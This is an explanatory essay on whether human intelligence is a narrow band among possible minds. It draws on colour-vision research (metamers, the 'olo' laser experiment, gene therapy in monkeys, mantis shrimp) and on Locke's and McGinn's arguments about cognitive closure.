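# Whether Human Intelligence Is a Narrow Band in a Wider Range of Possible Intelligences

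## What it means to call human intelligence a narrow band

People who call human intelligence a narrow band picture intelligence as a long scale. Simple animals are near the bottom, humans occupy a thin strip somewhere above them, and the scale continues to intelligence greater than any person's. In this picture, the least and most intelligent people are close together, however far apart they seem to each other. Writers often compare the strip to visible light, the small part of the electromagnetic spectrum that human eyes can see.

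Writers disagree about whether human intelligence is a narrow band. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), draws all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of the minds that could exist in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. Others hold that human thought is universal, meaning that a person with enough time and memory could work out anything that any mind could. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that nobody can rank all intelligent beings on one line without arbitrary choices, and that without such a line there is nowhere to mark a band.

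People disagree partly because "human intelligence is a narrow band" can mean at least four different things, and a person can consistently believe some of them and deny the rest.

### Minds, intelligence, spectra and spaces

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) defines a mind as "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment", and he considers only minds that can interact with their surroundings and with other minds. Such a mind is a working system that knows something about the world around it and uses that knowledge to act. By this definition, a dog has a mind, and a robot or a computer program can have one too.

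Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals or solve problems across many situations. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, gives nearly the same definition but emphasizes variety, looking for an agent that can adapt to a type of environment it has never met. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the agent must succeed by using information. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the word more narrowly, for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Agents usually rank the same in intelligence under the broad and narrow senses, but not always. For example, a person with a library and a laboratory achieves more than the same person without them, but may not plan or remember any better.

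A spectrum orders things by a single quantity, as wavelength orders the pure colours of light. A space can order things by many quantities, as a map does with latitude and longitude, so neither of two towns is "further along" until somebody picks a direction. The phrase "the space of possible minds" goes back to a 1984 paper by the British computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman. Sloman expected the space to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum", and to have many extremes (quoted in Ball, 2022, *The Book of Minds*). Shanahan includes in it every mind that has arisen on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every form of AI that people might build.

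Writers agree less on what a point in this space represents. Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, gives the space one axis for every conceivable ability, so a mind's position represents what it can do. Yampolskiy treats minds as programs, so a position represents how a mind is built. Two minds with exactly the same abilities would share a point in Havel's space but could be far apart in Yampolskiy's. Sloman wanted to study both the abilities and the mechanisms that explain them, and later writers often switch between the two without saying so.

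### Four claims

The *claim about level* is that intelligence much higher than the best human's is possible. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) sets a demanding standard, defining a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

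Carlsmith supports the claim about level by pointing to the brain's physical constraints. The brain has to fit inside a skull, it runs on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. Artificial systems need not have any of these limits, so he concludes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". The constraints are real, but it is a further step to claim that lifting them would produce much better thinking and not just more of it. Carlsmith calls this very likely and supports it with the differences in ability we already see among humans and between species.

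The *claim about kind* is that human minds are a small part of the variety of minds that could exist. Yudkowsky makes this claim by drawing human minds as a dot. He draws the dot small because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another and all humans share one brain architecture, whereas two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. The AI researcher Karpathy goes further in *The space of minds*, describing all animal intelligence as "a single point (or a little cloud)". But "small" has no definite meaning without a rule for assigning sizes to regions of the space of possible minds. Mathematicians call such a rule a measure.

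The *claim about reach* is that other possible minds can grasp some truths or concepts that no human can. Yampolskiy offers an argument that seems to support this claim but does not establish it. He argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have vastly more, so no human could ever fully understand those minds. But he counts one mind as understanding another's function when it can predict the other's output with high accuracy, which is a demanding standard. A person may be unable to predict what a large system will do next and still have every concept needed to describe how it works.

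The last claim, the *claim about human spread*, is that the differences among humans are small compared with the differences between humans and other possible minds. Yampolskiy also makes this claim, calling the differences between human minds trivial in the context of the full range of designs. Whether it is true depends on both how much people vary and how much other minds differ from us.

### Why the claims come apart

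If engineers copied a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and ran the copy a thousand times faster than the original, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives more extreme figures. At ten thousand times human speed, such a copy could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon (four years of work would take about three and a half hours), and at a million times it could finish a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The copy's level is higher than ours, because it would succeed in many situations where a person runs out of time, but its kind is the same. It would reason as the original did, make the same sorts of mistakes, and be unable to form any concept that the original could never form, however long it thought. If human minds and faster copies of them were the only minds possible, the claim about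 level would be true and the claims about kind and reach would both be false.

This case depends on not treating speed as a difference of kind, but some writers do treat it as one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list speed among the features that make an intelligence more or less like ours. Yampolskiy generates an infinite set of mind designs by adding a delay after every step of a program, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the next, and so on. That is a legitimate way to count designs, but it would make the claim about kind trivially true. The claim is interesting only if a difference of kind means a difference in how a mind represents things, learns and reasons, and a delay changes none of those.

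Level can also rise without an increase in speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, describes two ways. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster. The summary uses "reach" for the tasks that a form of superintelligence can carry out directly or by first developing another form. The claim about reach in this report concerns concepts rather than performance. The two differ because a mind might perform a task that no human can, by means that a human could follow afterwards.

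A mind can differ from ours in kind while being at the same level. Octopuses, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, have a cognitive architecture very dissimilar to ours. If a line of octopuses kept that architecture but evolved to do exactly as well as people at every task, they would be strange on the inside but solve nothing that we cannot. If every other possible mind were like this, strange in its own way but no more capable than a human, the claim about kind would be true and the claim about level false. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it does not, without ranking either as more capable. They also distinguish outward familiarity, which concerns behaviour, from inward familiarity, which concerns mechanism.

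Two people can differ widely in ability while sharing every concept that bears on a task. A chess grandmaster and a weak club player both know the rules and understand what a pin, a fork and a sacrifice are, yet the grandmaster wins every game. The gap between an ordinary person and a genius therefore gives no direct evidence that some thoughts lie beyond all humans.

How widely human intelligence varies is a separate question from how high it sits on the scale of possible intelligence, but the two are easy to confuse because the word "narrow" suggests empty room on both sides. If no possible mind could do much better than the best human, while mice, insects and thermostats fell far below, humans would still form a narrow band, but the claim about level would be false because that band would sit at the top of the scale. Conversely, suppose a fair test of intelligence scored people from 10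 to 100 and the highest possible score was 200. Minds much more intelligent than any human would then be possible, yet humans would cover nearly half of the scale.

The claims about reach and kind are not quite independent. A mind that grasps something no human can grasp must differ from human minds in some respect, so the claim about reach implies at least a small difference of kind. It does not imply the whole claim about kind, because one exception would not make human minds a small part of the variety of possible minds.

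Published work sometimes confuses these claims. *Artificial Fun* (2016), which treats possible minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms, argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones because human minds form a tiny subset of that set and can run only a limited number of the algorithms. This premise about kind doesn't support a conclusion about level, since most of the other algorithms might be worse at everything.

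### Intelligence and experience

All four claims concern what minds can do or understand, not what, if anything, it feels like to be one. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Seth describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mostly about being. Solving a crossword takes intelligence, while consciousness is experience, such as the blueness of the sky or the bitterness of coffee. Seth follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in saying that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be it.

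Intelligence and consciousness go together in people, which is weak evidence that they go together everywhere. Seth thinks people associate the two partly because they take the human case as the definition. He notes that many people wonder whether chatbots are conscious, but he knows of nobody who has claimed that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, is conscious. He considers the two kinds of system rather similar internally. The contrast suggests that fluent language influences people's judgements about consciousness, though it does not settle whether either system is conscious.

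Shanahan tends to think that general intelligence does not require consciousness. He also doubts that consciousness is one thing, and imagines a machine that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. Bostrom defined superintelligence so as to leave open whether it is conscious. Seth's journal article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explains that nobody can say definitively whether a capable AI is conscious, because researchers do not agree on the minimal conditions that suffice for consciousness.

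Proving that much higher intelligence is possible would not show that a wider range of experience is possible. Having experiences that humans lack also does not imply higher intelligence. A fish that detects electric fields in water may have sensations that no human has ever had, but it is still worse than a person at most problems.

### Language models and benchmarks

Much of the recent evidence about non-human minds comes from large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers cut an enormous quantity of human writing into short pieces and train a program to predict which piece comes next. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to make better predictions slightly more likely. Developers usually then train the model further by setting it problems and rewarding success, and they test versions on users to see which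 ones people prefer. According to Karpathy, most of the training signal still comes from imitating human text. He calls these models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but admits that the contact is muddled because the models learned from what humans wrote.

Researchers usually measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. They use the scores to compare systems with one another or with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use IQ tests as an example of a benchmark to show the danger of reading too much into a score. Language models already do better than the average person on these tests. In humans, a high score may go along with a wider set of abilities, but it may not in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same caution to failure. If a model fails a task any child could do, it has a gap in its abilities,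 but we can't tell from that failure alone how capable it is at other tasks.

Benchmarks also give better evidence about some of the four claims than others. A score above the best human's is direct evidence about level on the tasks tested. It is much weaker evidence about kind, since two systems can earn the same score by very different methods. It is weaker still about reach, because if a system had a concept that no person could form, the people marking its answers might see that it had succeeded but would be unable to see what it had understood.

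## Human colour vision and the argument from it to thought

The human eye does not respond to most wavelengths of light, and it sends the brain so little detail about the rest that many different lights look the same. Writers who compare human thought with human sight usually mention only the invisible wavelengths, but the lost detail suggests a less obvious way thought could be limited.

### How the eye sees colour

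Light is electromagnetic radiation, and its wavelength is the distance from one crest of the wave to the next. Human eyes respond to wavelengths from roughly 380 to 700 nanometres (nm, or billionths of a metre). Ultraviolet light, X-rays and gamma rays have shorter wavelengths, and infrared light and radio waves have longer ones. The visible range has no exact edges. CIE's *visible radiation* (2020), a definition from the international body that sets lighting standards, puts the lower edge between 360 and 400 nm and the upper edge between 760 and 830 nm, because the edges depend on how much light reaches the eye and on who is looking. A few people can see further into the ultraviolet and infrared than most, according to the paper *The Molecular Mechanism of Retina Light Injury*.

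Colour vision depends on cones, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina at the back of the eye. Most people have three types. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), the vision scientist John Mollon says that the three types respond most strongly to violet, green and yellow-green light. Researchers call them S, M and L cones, for short, middle and long wavelengths. A cone's response varies only in strength, so a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well can produce the same response as a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs badly. The visual system therefore has to work out colour by comparing the responses of different types of cone.

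A simplified eye shows how much this process loses. Suppose light came in only four wavelengths, so that four numbers described any light completely. Cone A adds up the light at the first two wavelengths, so its sensitivities are (1, 1, 0, 0). Cone B adds up the middle two, (0, 1, 1, 0), and cone C the last two, (0, 0, 1, 1). Two different lights enter this eye, which then gains a fourth type of cone, D, that responds only to the first wavelength.

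| Light | Cone A | Cone B | Cone C | Added cone D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
| (1, 2, 1, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |

With cones A, B and C alone, both lights produce (3, 3, 3), so they look identical, but an eye that also has cone D can distinguish them. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they have different spectra but look the same because they excite the eye's receptors equally.

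Going from one of these two lights to the other removes a unit of light at each of the first and third wavelengths and adds a unit at each of the second and fourth. Every cone loses one unit and gains one, so its total does not change. A swap of any other size also leaves the totals unchanged, so the infinitely many lights between (3, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 3) all look the same to this eye.

Real eyes lose more. If you measure a spectrum every 10 nm from 380 to 700 nm, you get 33 numbers, and three types of cone reduce them to three. That leaves 30 independent ways to change a light without changing how it looks, as long as the amount of light at each wavelength stays at or above zero. Colour screens depend on this loss. A television shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and Scientific American's *Parallels between shrimp and human color vision* notes that light of a single wavelength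 can produce the same yellow. *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique back at least to 1861, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell made a full-colour picture by superimposing red, green and blue images.

Adding a type of cone does not always help. A cone with sensitivities (1, 2, 1, 0) would always respond with the sum of A's response and B's, so it would give the brain no new information. Someone with only A, B and C could tell the two lights apart without a new cone by looking at them through glass that blocks the first wavelength. The lights reaching the eye would then be (0, 1, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 2), and the cones would respond with (1, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 3).

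### Two ways in which thought could be limited

The counterpart in thought of light we cannot see is a thing we have no concept of. The philosopher Colin McGinn gives the example of monkeys and electrons in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). Everything a monkey touches contains electrons, but presumably no monkey can form the concept of an electron.

The counterpart of metamers in thought is a single concept that covers different things. For centuries people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. Their concept applied to both minerals but did not distinguish between them.

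A merged concept can be harder to notice than a missing one. McGinn points out that a creature may recognise a problem without being able to form the concepts needed to solve it, so somebody with no concept of electricity can still wonder about lightning. Somebody who has one concept for two things may have nothing to wonder about. But the jade case also shows that a merged concept need not be permanent. Chemists separated the two minerals by analysing them, which revealed a difference that people could not see, as the coloured glass did in the example above.

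### How narrow the visible range is

People often say that visible light is a tiny part of the spectrum, but how tiny depends on the scale. Here, the spectrum is taken to run from gamma rays at 10⁻¹² metres to radio waves at 10⁴ metres in wavelength, and light from 380 to 700 nm counts as visible.

| Scale | Whole range | Visible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 10⁴ metres | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ metres | about 3 in 100 billion |
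| Frequency (waves per second) | 3 × 10²⁰ hertz | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hertz | about 1 in a million |
| Logarithm of either | 16 tenfold steps | 0.27 of a step | about 1.7% |

All three rows describe the same light and the same eyes, yet the largest share is about 500 million times the smallest. Radio waves between one and ten kilometres long take up 90% of the wavelength scale, while the shortest gamma rays take up almost all of the frequency scale. The logarithmic scale gives every doubling equal space, as a piano keyboard does with octaves. The whole range covers about 53 octaves, and human eyes see a little less than one.

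In *The Umwelt*, a short essay for Edge, the neuroscientist David Eagleman puts the visible part at less than a ten-trillionth of the spectrum, without mentioning a scale. A linear scale of wavelength gives that figure if the spectrum includes radio waves more than about 3,200 kilometres long. A logarithmic scale can't give a figure close to it, because the spectrum would need to cover more than two trillion tenfold steps. The choice of scale matters far more than exactly where the visible range begins and ends. With the widest limits that the CIE allows, 360 to 830 nm, the logarithmic share rises only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

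Each of these scales is a different measure, and none is the correct one. A radio engineer and a chemist might reasonably choose differently.

### A colour that no ordinary light produces

The eye's limits could come from its receptors or from what the brain does with their signals. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by changing the signals and seeing what happens.

In the simplified eye, no light can excite cone B alone, because both wavelengths that B absorbs also excite A or C. The same is true of M cones in a real eye, because their range lies between those of the L and S cones and overlaps with them completely. Fong and colleagues avoided this by aiming a laser at individual cells.

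The researchers first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified the type of each. During the experiment, an infrared camera system followed the tiny movements that an eye makes even when a person tries to hold it still. A computer used the camera images to aim about 100,000 pulses of laser light per second at chosen cones. The person saw a small square, a little under two full moons wide, slightly to one side of the point they were looking at. When the system aimed only at M cones, people saw an extremely intense blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". According to Mollon, the name refers to 0:1:0, the intended ratio of signals from the long-, middle- and short-wave cones.

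Five people made 222 colour matches, adjusting an ordinary coloured light until it looked the same as the laser square. Participants had to dilute olo with white before it matched even the purest teal light, which came from a laser tuned to between 501 and 512 nm. Light of a single wavelength gives the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce, so a colour that needs diluting to match it must lie outside the normal range. Everyone rated olo's saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the pure teals.

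The researchers also ran trials in which they deliberately aimed every pulse two cones away from its target. People then saw the laser's natural colour. In another test, people had to identify the angle of a red line on an olo background, or the direction in which a red dot was rotating. They did this reliably when the pulses hit their targets and could only guess when the pulses missed. These controls are convincing evidence that the effect came from exciting particular cones. However, only five people took part, and three were coauthors of the paper, although they did not know which condition they were seeing. The aim was also imprecise. The researchers' best estimate is that only a third of the light that cones captured went to the intended cell, and neighbouring cones caught the rest.

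Scientists disagree about whether olo is a new colour. The vision scientist John Barbur, quoted in the NZ Herald, says it is not and calls it a more saturated green. Mollon agrees that it isn't a new hue, and he doubts that nobody had seen it before. Staring at the complementary colour and then looking at blue-green light might also push the eye's signals outside their normal range. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Is there a colour never seen before*, thinks the researchers can fairly claim a novel colour, but adds that the brain interpreted the strange signal within its usual frame of reference, as a kind of green. These writers mostly agree about what happened in the eye but disagree about how different a sensation must be to count as a new colour.

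It matters more for the comparison with thought that the experiment gave people a new colour sensation without enabling them to detect anything new about the world. No object outside the laboratory is olo, and seeing olo does not help anyone tell two metamers apart. Similarly, a brain could enter a state that no human brain had ever been in without understanding anything that no human had understood before.

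### Monkeys with a new type of cone

*Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that gave monkeys a new ability to distinguish colours. Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind. Those in the study had only two types of cone because they lacked the gene for the L pigment.

Two adult monkeys first spent more than a year taking a colour test. In each trial, a patch of coloured dots appeared among grey dots in one of three places, and the monkey received juice for touching it. The monkeys went through 16 hues three times. They easily found the patches that look blue or yellow to an animal with two types of cone, but they could never tell one blue-green hue or one red-violet hue from grey. Their scores did not improve with practice.

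The researchers then injected a virus carrying the human gene for the L pigment beneath the monkeys' retinas. The team estimated that between 15% and 36% of the M cones began to make the new pigment as well as their own. This changed the wavelengths those cones responded to and gave the monkeys a third type of signal. About 20 weeks after the injections, both monkeys began to find the blue-green and red-violet patches. They still needed stronger colours than a female monkey born with three types of cone, but the improvement had lasted more than two years when the team published its results.

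The new pigment might only have changed which hue looked grey to the monkeys, leaving them with still only two useful signals. To check this, the team tested the nearby hues that could have become the new blind spot, and the monkeys could see those too. They could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet. Three other monkeys had received a smaller dose of a slightly different version of the gene, and their cones showed no reliable change. The colour vision of the one the team tested was no better a year later, so the injections alone did not explain the improvement in the first monkeys.

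Mancuso and colleagues conclude that an adult brain can use a third type of cone without having grown up with one. The monkeys' colour vision improved at about the time the cones had made plenty of pigment, so the researchers think the monkeys' brains needed no rewiring and may have handled the new signal with circuits that already compared blue with yellow. They do not claim to know whether the monkeys had new sensations of red and green, because the tests measured only what the animals could tell apart.

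This result can support two opposite views about thought. One gene helped the monkeys a great deal although more than a year of practice had not helped at all, so there are some biological limits that effort cannot remove. But the limit was in the receptors, and the rest of the visual system could use information it had never received before. This suggests that the parts of a brain that process information can be more general than the organs that supply it.

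The monkeys gained a dimension of colour that most people already have, so the experiment doesn't show that people could gain a fourth. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (2024) describes a computer model of the visual system that reproduced the monkeys' change from two dimensions of colour to three. The model went from three dimensions to four when the researchers added a fourth type of cone. This is only a prediction about people. Fong and colleagues suggest testing it with their laser, by sending the brain the signals it would receive if some of a person's cones contained a different pigment.

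### Mantis shrimps and their twelve colour receptors

Having more types of colour receptor does not always mean better colour vision. Mantis shrimps, which are small marine predators, have up to 12 types, covering wavelengths from the deep ultraviolet to the far red. Yet Thoen, How and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, found that they are surprisingly bad at telling colours apart. A later column on rabble.ca that compares the potential of AI to mantis shrimp vision nevertheless credits the animals with the best colour vision on the planet.

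*The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite* (Yong, 2014) describes Hanne Thoen's test of colour vision in mantis shrimps. She showed each animal two optic fibres of different colours and gave it food for attacking the right one. She then gradually made the colours more alike until the animal could no longer choose correctly. The shrimps needed a difference in wavelength of 15 to 25 nm to tell the colours apart. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gives the corresponding figures as 1 to 8 nm for humans and 5 to 20 nm for honeybees, depending on the part of the spectrum.

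Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps recognise colours instead of discriminating between them. Most animals with colour vision compare the signals from different receptors, and small changes in the comparison reveal small changes in wavelength. A mantis shrimp might instead match the whole pattern of 12 signals against a set of stored patterns, which could be fast but would be coarse. If the shrimps relied only on patterns, they should struggle to tell pale colours from grey, because the two produce similar patterns across the 12 receptors. But Streets, England and Marshall (2022), in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, found that the shrimps could tell them apart. When Wang and Marshall then tested the animals under coloured light, the shrimps picked out green and red targets from grey ones but struggled with blue. Wang and Marshall conclude that the shrimps combine pattern-matching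 with the kind of comparison that other animals make.

Nobody knows yet why the mantis shrimp's elaborate eye discriminates colours so poorly. Science News' *Mantis shrimp’s bizarre visual system may save brainpower* raises the possibility that the animals do better in daily life than in a laboratory. Their inner workings may also be less alien than their eyes suggest. Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of neural computations*, report a parallel between the strategies that mantis shrimp and primate brains use to decode colour.

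The range of wavelengths an animal can detect is separate from how finely it can tell them apart. Mantis shrimps detect light that people cannot, but they confuse colours that people easily distinguish. Similarly, a mind might have concepts that no human could form and still be worse than a person at most tasks. The claim about reach would be true of such a mind, but its existence would not support the claim about level.

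Streets and colleagues say that an eye that compares its receptors needs only about four types, over the range that mantis shrimps see, to decode almost all the colour information on Earth. If natural lights seldom differ in the ways that the human eye ignores, the three numbers it keeps out of 33 preserve most of the information about the colours people actually meet, and the eye misses much less than the count of dimensions suggests. How much a mind loses by lacking a concept also depends on how often the difference that the concept would mark occurs in the world.

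### The comparison from Locke to Levin

Philosophers compared the limits of the senses with the limits of the mind long before anyone knew about cones. The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Of Simple Ideas*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that people build all their ideas from simple ones, such as the coldness of ice or the scent of a lily. These come only from the senses or from observing one's own mind. A person can combine them in an almost infinite variety of ways but cannot invent a new simple idea. Locke challenged readers to imagine a taste they had never tasted.

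He then argued that if people had been born with only four senses, they could not have imagined the qualities perceived by the fifth, just as we cannot imagine those of a sixth, seventh or eighth. He thought it presumptuous to deny that creatures elsewhere might have such senses. He wrote that we might know as little about their faculties as a worm shut in one drawer of a cabinet knows of "the senses or understanding of a man".

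In that phrase Locke moves from the senses to the understanding without a separate argument, and he did not think he needed one. If all the materials of thought came from sensation and self-observation, a creature with more senses would have more to think with. He expected such creatures to exist partly because he thought variety and excellence suited the wisdom and power of God.

McGinn reached a similar conclusion from biology. He argued that minds evolved just as bodies did, with different strengths and blind spots in different species, so a monkey may understand what a rat cannot. He pointed out that the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible parts, whether or not a given creature can form any idea of them. He wanted to show that humans might be permanently unable to form the concept that explains how brains produce consciousness, even if consciousness is not supernatural.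 He called this inability cognitive closure.

Eagleman's essay emphasises that creatures seldom notice what they lack. He takes the word *umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it in 1909 for the part of the world that an animal can detect. A tick's umwelt contains temperature and the smell of butyric acid, and a black ghost knifefish's contains electrical fields. According to Eagleman, each creature presumably takes its umwelt to be the whole of reality. People born blind do not experience a dark hole where sight should be, and colour-blind people do not think about extra colours until they learn that others can see them.

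McGinn uses invisible light to explain how a limit on human thought could be permanent, but the biologist Michael Levin, in *Against Mind-Blindness*, uses it as an example of people getting past a limit. People once thought lightning, static electricity, magnets and light were different kinds of thing. The theory of electromagnetism unified them, placed visible light on a continuum with radiation that nobody could see, and led to technology for using that radiation. Levin thinks a good theory of minds could do the same for cells, animals, AI systems and other agents that people have trouble recognising as minds. In his example, people made the opposite mistake to the one about jade, since they had several concepts for one thing, and they corrected it themselves.

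### The argument from sight to thought

The most direct argument from colour vision to the claim about reach goes like this:

1. Human senses respond to only part of what exists.
2. The faculties with which people form concepts are products of evolution, as the senses are.
3. Things outside a creature's faculties are no less real than things inside them.
4. So some truths or concepts probably lie outside human thought.

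McGinn supplies most of the pieces, although he does not rest his case about consciousness on them alone.

Our senses cover only part of reality, but the way people discovered this creates a problem for the rest of the argument. Fong and colleagues used infrared light at 840 nm to photograph the retina and at 940 nm to measure distortions in the eye's optics. Their instruments converted the results into images and numbers that people could use. People can understand infrared light without seeing it as a colour, and physicists describe it with the same equations as green light. Humans already have a concept of every invisible wavelength that a writer can name. The electromagnetic spectrum is therefore a clear example of a limit on perception that does not also limit thought.

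McGinn accepts that limits on perception need not be limits on thought. He imagines a mind whose ideas must all be copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom or understand physics. Locke believed that humans were in roughly this position and concluded that the true science of matter was beyond us. McGinn says Locke now appears to have been wrong about that. People learned about atoms by working out what unseen things must be like to produce the effects they could see.

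A defender of the argument could reply that the senses are only one example of the general fact that evolved faculties have limits. Human concept-forming faculties certainly evolved, but it is harder to say whether they have limits like the eye's, because concepts combine in a way that receptors do not. If a person could distinguish a hundred levels in each of the three cone signals, there would be at most a million possible combinations. Nobody can build a fourth type of signal by combining two colours they have seen. But a person who understands "number" and "divide" can build the concept of a prime number, use that to ask whether the primes ever run out, and go on from there. A thousand concepts can be arranged in a thousand trillion strings of five, most of them nonsense, and the strings can also be longer.

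An unlimited supply of thoughts can still leave some out. Adding even numbers together gives infinitely many results, but never an odd one. Human concepts could likewise combine endlessly without ever producing certain ideas. McGinn points out that the human mind must work by some principles, and that it is a substantial claim that those principles are enough to solve every problem people can formulate. Anyone who says that humans can understand everything therefore needs an argument. But this shows only that a limit is possible, as McGinn himself says before he offers his specific argument about consciousness.

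Things outside a creature's faculties are no less real. Infrared light existed before anybody detected it, and a truth beyond all human concepts, if there were one, would still be true. This is a reply to the view that whatever we cannot conceive of cannot exist, but it is not evidence that there is such a truth.

The weakest part of the conclusion is therefore the word "probably". Supporting it requires showing that faculties for forming concepts usually have limits of this kind. Sight, hearing and smell are poor evidence for that, because they supply information rather than form theories about it. The difference between rats and monkeys that McGinn mentions is better evidence, because it concerns what animals can understand, but it has nothing to do with colour.

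Light also differs from thought in that instruments can measure its wavelength without relying on the eye. A physicist can mark the wavelengths where human vision begins and ends, then calculate the visible share of the spectrum on any chosen scale. Thought has no agreed counterpart to wavelength, so nobody can calculate what share of possible thoughts humans can have. Levin hopes for a theory that would reveal a continuum of minds, but that continuum is still a proposal.

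The colour comparison is more successful as a warning that we shouldn't expect people to notice if human thought leaves something out. Eagleman's colour-blind people do not notice that they are missing hues until somebody tells them. So the fact that most people do not sense any limit to their understanding is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

Locke's challenge about taste also still stands, but for experiences, not theories. A person born blind can learn the physics of light and everything in this section about cones and metamers. McGinn says that this person cannot grasp the concept of an experience of red, and that sighted people likewise cannot grasp the concept of an echolocating bat's experiences.

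Metamers suggest a way to look for limits that the usual comparison with invisible light does not. If two things fall under the same human concept but keep behaving differently, the concept probably leaves out a difference between them. People can discover this from the results without yet knowing what the difference is. A machine might reveal such a gap by reliably sorting images that experts could not tell apart. That would still not prove that the difference was beyond human understanding, just as the two lights that looked identical to the simplified eye could be told apart through coloured glass.

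## Whether some thoughts are beyond every human

Philosophers disagree about whether there are concepts that no human mind can form, and some doubt that the idea makes sense. People can build cameras that detect infrared light, which human eyes can't see, but nobody knows how to build anything that would detect such a concept.

### Cognitive closure

Much of the debate uses a definition from McGinn. A type of mind, M, is cognitively closed to a property, P, if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". M is closed to a theory if those procedures cannot extend to understanding it. Closure depends on how a mind can form concepts, whichever concepts it already has. Isaac Newton had never heard of genes, but he was not closed to them, because he could form concepts in the same ways as the people who later discovered them.

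McGinn extends his comparison of rats and monkeys to humans, who can grasp things monkeys cannot. This series makes a limit on human understanding plausible but does not prove it, since some species could be the first to have no such limit.

McGinn's clearest example of closure is an imaginary mind whose ideas must all be copies of things it has perceived. He calls it Humean, after the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought human minds were like this. A Humean mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter, and could wonder why. But it would never find the answer, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive. McGinn expects that a fairly intelligent Humean mind would find the physical world permanently baffling, although nothing about gases is mysterious in itself.

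McGinn credits this general view of the mind to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they systematically cannot solve. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) rejects the view, but reports that Chomsky considers it a truism, for anyone who accepts modern biology, that human cognition has limits. Fodor argued, without relying on evolution, that any finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

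Limits on how a system represents things do not always limit what it can represent. Decimal notation has only ten digits and strict rules for combining them, yet it can express every whole number. Fodor is surely right that human minds have a structure, but he needs a further argument that this structure makes some thoughts impossible for humans.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn makes such an argument about one case, the property of the brain that explains how it produces consciousness. He assumes that this property exists because he thinks the alternative is to accept a miracle. He then argues that people can look for it in only two places and will not find it in either.

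People can look inward at their own experience, which tells them what it is like to see yellow but not how seeing yellow depends on the brain. McGinn thinks no amount of careful attention would change that. People can also study the brain itself, but the senses present it as an object with parts arranged in space, and McGinn cannot conceive of any spatial arrangement that would make it clear why the brain is conscious.

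Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, so McGinn also has to rule out inference. He says people form concepts of unseen things by extending what they can see, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. He adds that explaining physical observations only requires more physical properties, so someone who observed a brain would never have a reason to introduce the property that explains consciousness.

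This last step is open to dispute. Some concepts in modern physics are not enlarged or shrunken versions of anything people have seen. Researchers can also go beyond physical observations by recording what people say about their experiences while scanning their brains, then looking for a theory that explains both. McGinn would reply that such a theory could only list which brain states go with which experiences. That may be true of current theories, but it is harder to show that it must be true of every future one.

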